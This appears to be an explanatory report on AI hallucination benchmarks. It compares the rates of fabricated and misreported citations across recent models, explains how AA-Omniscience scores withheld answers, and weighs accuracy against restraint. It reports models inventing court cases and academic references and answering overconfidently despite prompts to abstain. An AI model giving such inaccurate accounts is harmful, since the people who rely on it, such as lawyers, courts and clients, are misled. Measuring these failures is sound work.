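HalluHard's *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard* gives a hallucination rate of about 30% for both models with search, which is right for Claude Opus 4.5 but too low for GPT-5.2. Search halved Claude Opus 4.5's average rate and cut GPT-5.2's by 29%. With search, GPT-5.2's rate rose by 2.1 points in law and Claude Opus 4.5's rose by 3.3 points in programming, but both increases are small enough to be due to chance.

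Both models date from late 2025 and have stronger successors. Newer and larger models from the same company generally did better on this test. For example, GPT-5's rate averaged 64.8% in its reasoning mode without search, compared with 53.8% for GPT-5.2. The best models of late 2026 may well have lower rates than those in the table.

Without search, both models did about 40 points better on law than on medicine. Part of the reason may be that a model can often support an answer to a bar-exam question with a well-known rule that thousands of web pages repeat, while a question about a guideline may depend on a detail inside one document. Fan and colleagues similarly suggest that paper titles appear often in training text but the details of their contents rarely do. With search, Claude Opus 4.5's rates in the four fields were almost equal.

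The averages mix two units, because the programming rate is measured per answer and the other three per claim. If 29.2% of claims fail, independently of one another, 82% of answers with five claims contain at least one failure (1 − 0.708^5). Errors probably cluster, which would lower that figure, but the share of medical answers with an unsupported claim is still likely to be above 29.2%.

Longer reasoning had mixed effects. On legal questions without search, GPT-5.2's rate fell from 46.4% with no reasoning to 28.8% with a little, rose to 33.5% at the medium setting, then fell to 25.7% at the highest. Claude Opus 4.5 stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting. As they reasoned more, both models cited more sources and made more claims, which gave them more opportunities for error.

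### Invented sources and misreported ones

A model can cite a source that doesn't exist, or it can cite a real one and misreport what it contains. Fan and colleagues give separate rates for bad citations and unsupported content on research questions, but a claim with an invented source usually fails both checks. Subtracting the rate for bad citations from the overall hallucination rate leaves the claims that cite a real source correctly but misreport it:

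| Model | Source missing or wrongly cited | Real source misreported | Claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no search | 28.1% | 47.2% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2, search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 47.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6% | 45.4% | 16.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 70.4% |

Search removed about four-fifths of the bad citations but was less effective at reducing misreporting of sources. Among claims with a sound citation, the share that misreported the source fell from 66% to 49% for GPT-5.2 and from 74% to 24% for Claude Opus 4.5. Checking only that GPT-5.2's sources existed would miss 88% of the errors that remained with search, just as a parser would miss a false link between two real objects in a STIX file.

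Part of the problem was that many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from their search results to check the details. Claude Opus 4.5 cited more encyclopedia pages, while GPT-5.2 cited more research papers. Claude Opus 4.5's rate may be lower partly because encyclopedia pages are easier to open and summarise, though a specialist might still prefer a citation to the original paper.

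Errors can also carry over from one answer to the next. In the three fields with citations, hallucination rates rose as the conversation continued, and 3–20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared later. Because the earlier answers are part of the prompt, a model can reuse an invented court case as if it were established evidence. In programming, the rate fell, probably because the follow-up questions narrowed the task to fixing one function or handling one special case.

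Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had identified 1,598 US court cases involving citations made up by AI, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. In one of them, two lawyers had to pay more than $110,000 after they submitted briefs with 15 nonexistent cases and eight false quotations. Voss also reports that Deloitte partially refunded the Australian government for a review priced at about A$440,000 because the review contained invented academic references and a made-up quotation.

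The tracker's count is not an error rate, because nobody knows how many court filings involved AI. The increase could come from wider use of AI, closer checking by judges and opposing lawyers, or both. The count probably also misses many citations that misreport real cases. A lawyer can look up a case name in a legal database almost as easily as an analyst can look up a CVE number, but has to read the judgment to find out whether it supports the argument.

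Fan and colleagues also used 350 short questions to test when models abstain. In art and academic research, models abstained more often on invented works than on obscure real ones. The researchers suggest that an obscure work leaves some traces in the training text, so a guess has a chance of being right. This doesn't mean that models can reliably recognise fakes, since ChatGPT couldn't reliably recognise fake CVE numbers.

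### Scoring answers that models withhold

AA-Omniscience comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields: business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources. Artificial Analysis tests the models without search and tells them in the prompt that admitting they don't know is better than giving a wrong answer.

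Some of the questions ask for facts as arbitrary as a CVE number. One asks which Arkansas county contained the farm in *Loveless v. Diehl*, a 1963 court case. Nobody could work out the answer, Faulkner County, from legal principles. Another asks which version of NumPy, a mathematics library, introduced a certain feature. The correct answer is 1.5.0, and "1.5" counts as wrong.

Another model sorts the answers into right, partly right, wrong and withheld. A right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses a point, and the other two earn nothing:

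score = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + withheld)

The hallucination rate excludes the questions that a model answers correctly. It is the share of the remaining questions to which the model gives a wrong answer, and is easily mistaken for the share of all questions. Voss makes this mistake by reporting that Gemini 4 Carbon hallucinates "4.2% of the time". The article also lists the model among those that answer at least 45% of questions correctly, so a rate of 4.2% would mean wrong answers to at most 2.3% of all questions (0.042 × 55%). The article may also name the wrong model. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the benchmark's current results page, lists a rate of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon.

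In the first results, from November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest, at 4.8. A program that withheld every answer would have scored zero and come fourth. Despite the prompt, all but one model tried to answer at least 65% of the questions. The SimpleQA experiment with stated penalties found the same overconfidence on a different set of questions.

Scores have improved greatly since then. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. On the harder set, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46.

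### More right answers and a worse rate

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the new set, with 68% of its answers right. Its score of 46 implies that 22% were wrong (68 − 46). Gemini 4 Carbon's share of right answers, *c*, follows from its score and its hallucination rate:

*c* − 0.11 × (1 − *c*) = 0.54, so *c* = 0.65 / 1.11 = 0.586

For every 1,000 questions, the two models' results are approximately:

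| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 680 | 586 |
| Wrong | 220 | 46 |
| Partly right or withheld | 100 | 368 |
| Score | 46 | 54 |
| Hallucination rate | 220/320 = 69% | 46/414 = 11% |

Claude Fable 5.1 gave 94 more right answers than Gemini 4 Carbon, but also 174 more wrong ones. It is the better choice if the harm from a wrong answer is less than about 0.54 (94/174) of the benefit from a right one. If the harm is greater than that, Gemini 4 Carbon is better. A researcher who will check every answer might prefer Claude Fable 5.1, while Gemini 4 Carbon suits a system that passes answers straight to customers. Both models answered from memory, and the result could change if they were able to search.

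The same split between accuracy and restraint appeared earlier in 2026. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model at the time, at 57%, but a hallucination rate of 86%, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 4.7.

A low hallucination rate can also make a weak model look more reliable than it is. In 2025 Claude 4.5 Haiku had one of the lower rates, 26%, but it answered only 16% of questions correctly and about 22% (0.26 × 84%) incorrectly. Jackson and colleagues suggest that such a model may still work well with a search tool, because it can recognise many of the questions it needs to look up.

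The best model also depended on the field. In 2025 Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Newer models have since overtaken all three overall. Artificial Analysis's charts, including the one for the current version, scale the results in each field separately, from the worst model to the best. Readers can therefore compare models on law, but can't tell from the charts whether models know less about law than about health.

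Most of the sources used to write the questions come from English-speaking countries, which matters particularly in law and medicine. For example, a good score on American and British legal facts is weak evidence that a model knows Brazilian law.

### Why law and medicine take longer to check

Facts like the location of the Arkansas farm are easy to grade, but much professional work has no single short answer. One of HalluHard's legal questions is whether a court can admit a witness's testimony in the trial of a mechanic accused of assaulting a nurse. The witness would testify that the mechanic said, the night before the assault, that he was going to visit his mother about 1,000 miles away.

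Under the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a person's statement of his present plans is usually admissible, because it falls under an exception to the rule against hearsay. A good answer could cite the rule, a Supreme Court decision or a textbook, so a grader can't check the citation against a single identifier. The correct answer can also depend on the jurisdiction, much as the right number for System Information Discovery depends on which ATT&CK catalogue the question is about. Competent lawyers may also disagree about how a rule applies to the facts, and a grader can't resolve that disagreement by checking a registry.

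Checking such answers takes much longer than looking up a number. The two postgraduates who checked HalluHard's research claims needed about ten hours for about 120 claims, or five minutes per claim, because they had to understand the papers first. A program can compare thousands of CVE numbers with the official list in that time. Even with the papers in front of them, the two disagreed on 7.5% of the decisions about content.

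Experts can reduce this work by writing their criteria in advance. HealthBench, a test from OpenAI, contains 5,000 conversations about health, with marking criteria written by doctors. Graders can then apply the doctors' judgement to many models without the doctors having to read every answer. But written criteria cover only the points their writers anticipated, so an answer could satisfy all of them and still contain an invented fact.

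Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work built with the legal AI company Harvey, addresses this with a second check. Its 120 tasks cover 24 areas of legal practice, and a panel of three judges marks each piece of work against a list of criteria. The current version also compares the work with the documents supplied for the task, and work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit even if it meets every criterion. This is closer to how a court would treat a brief with one invented case, but the judges still have to decide which errors are material.
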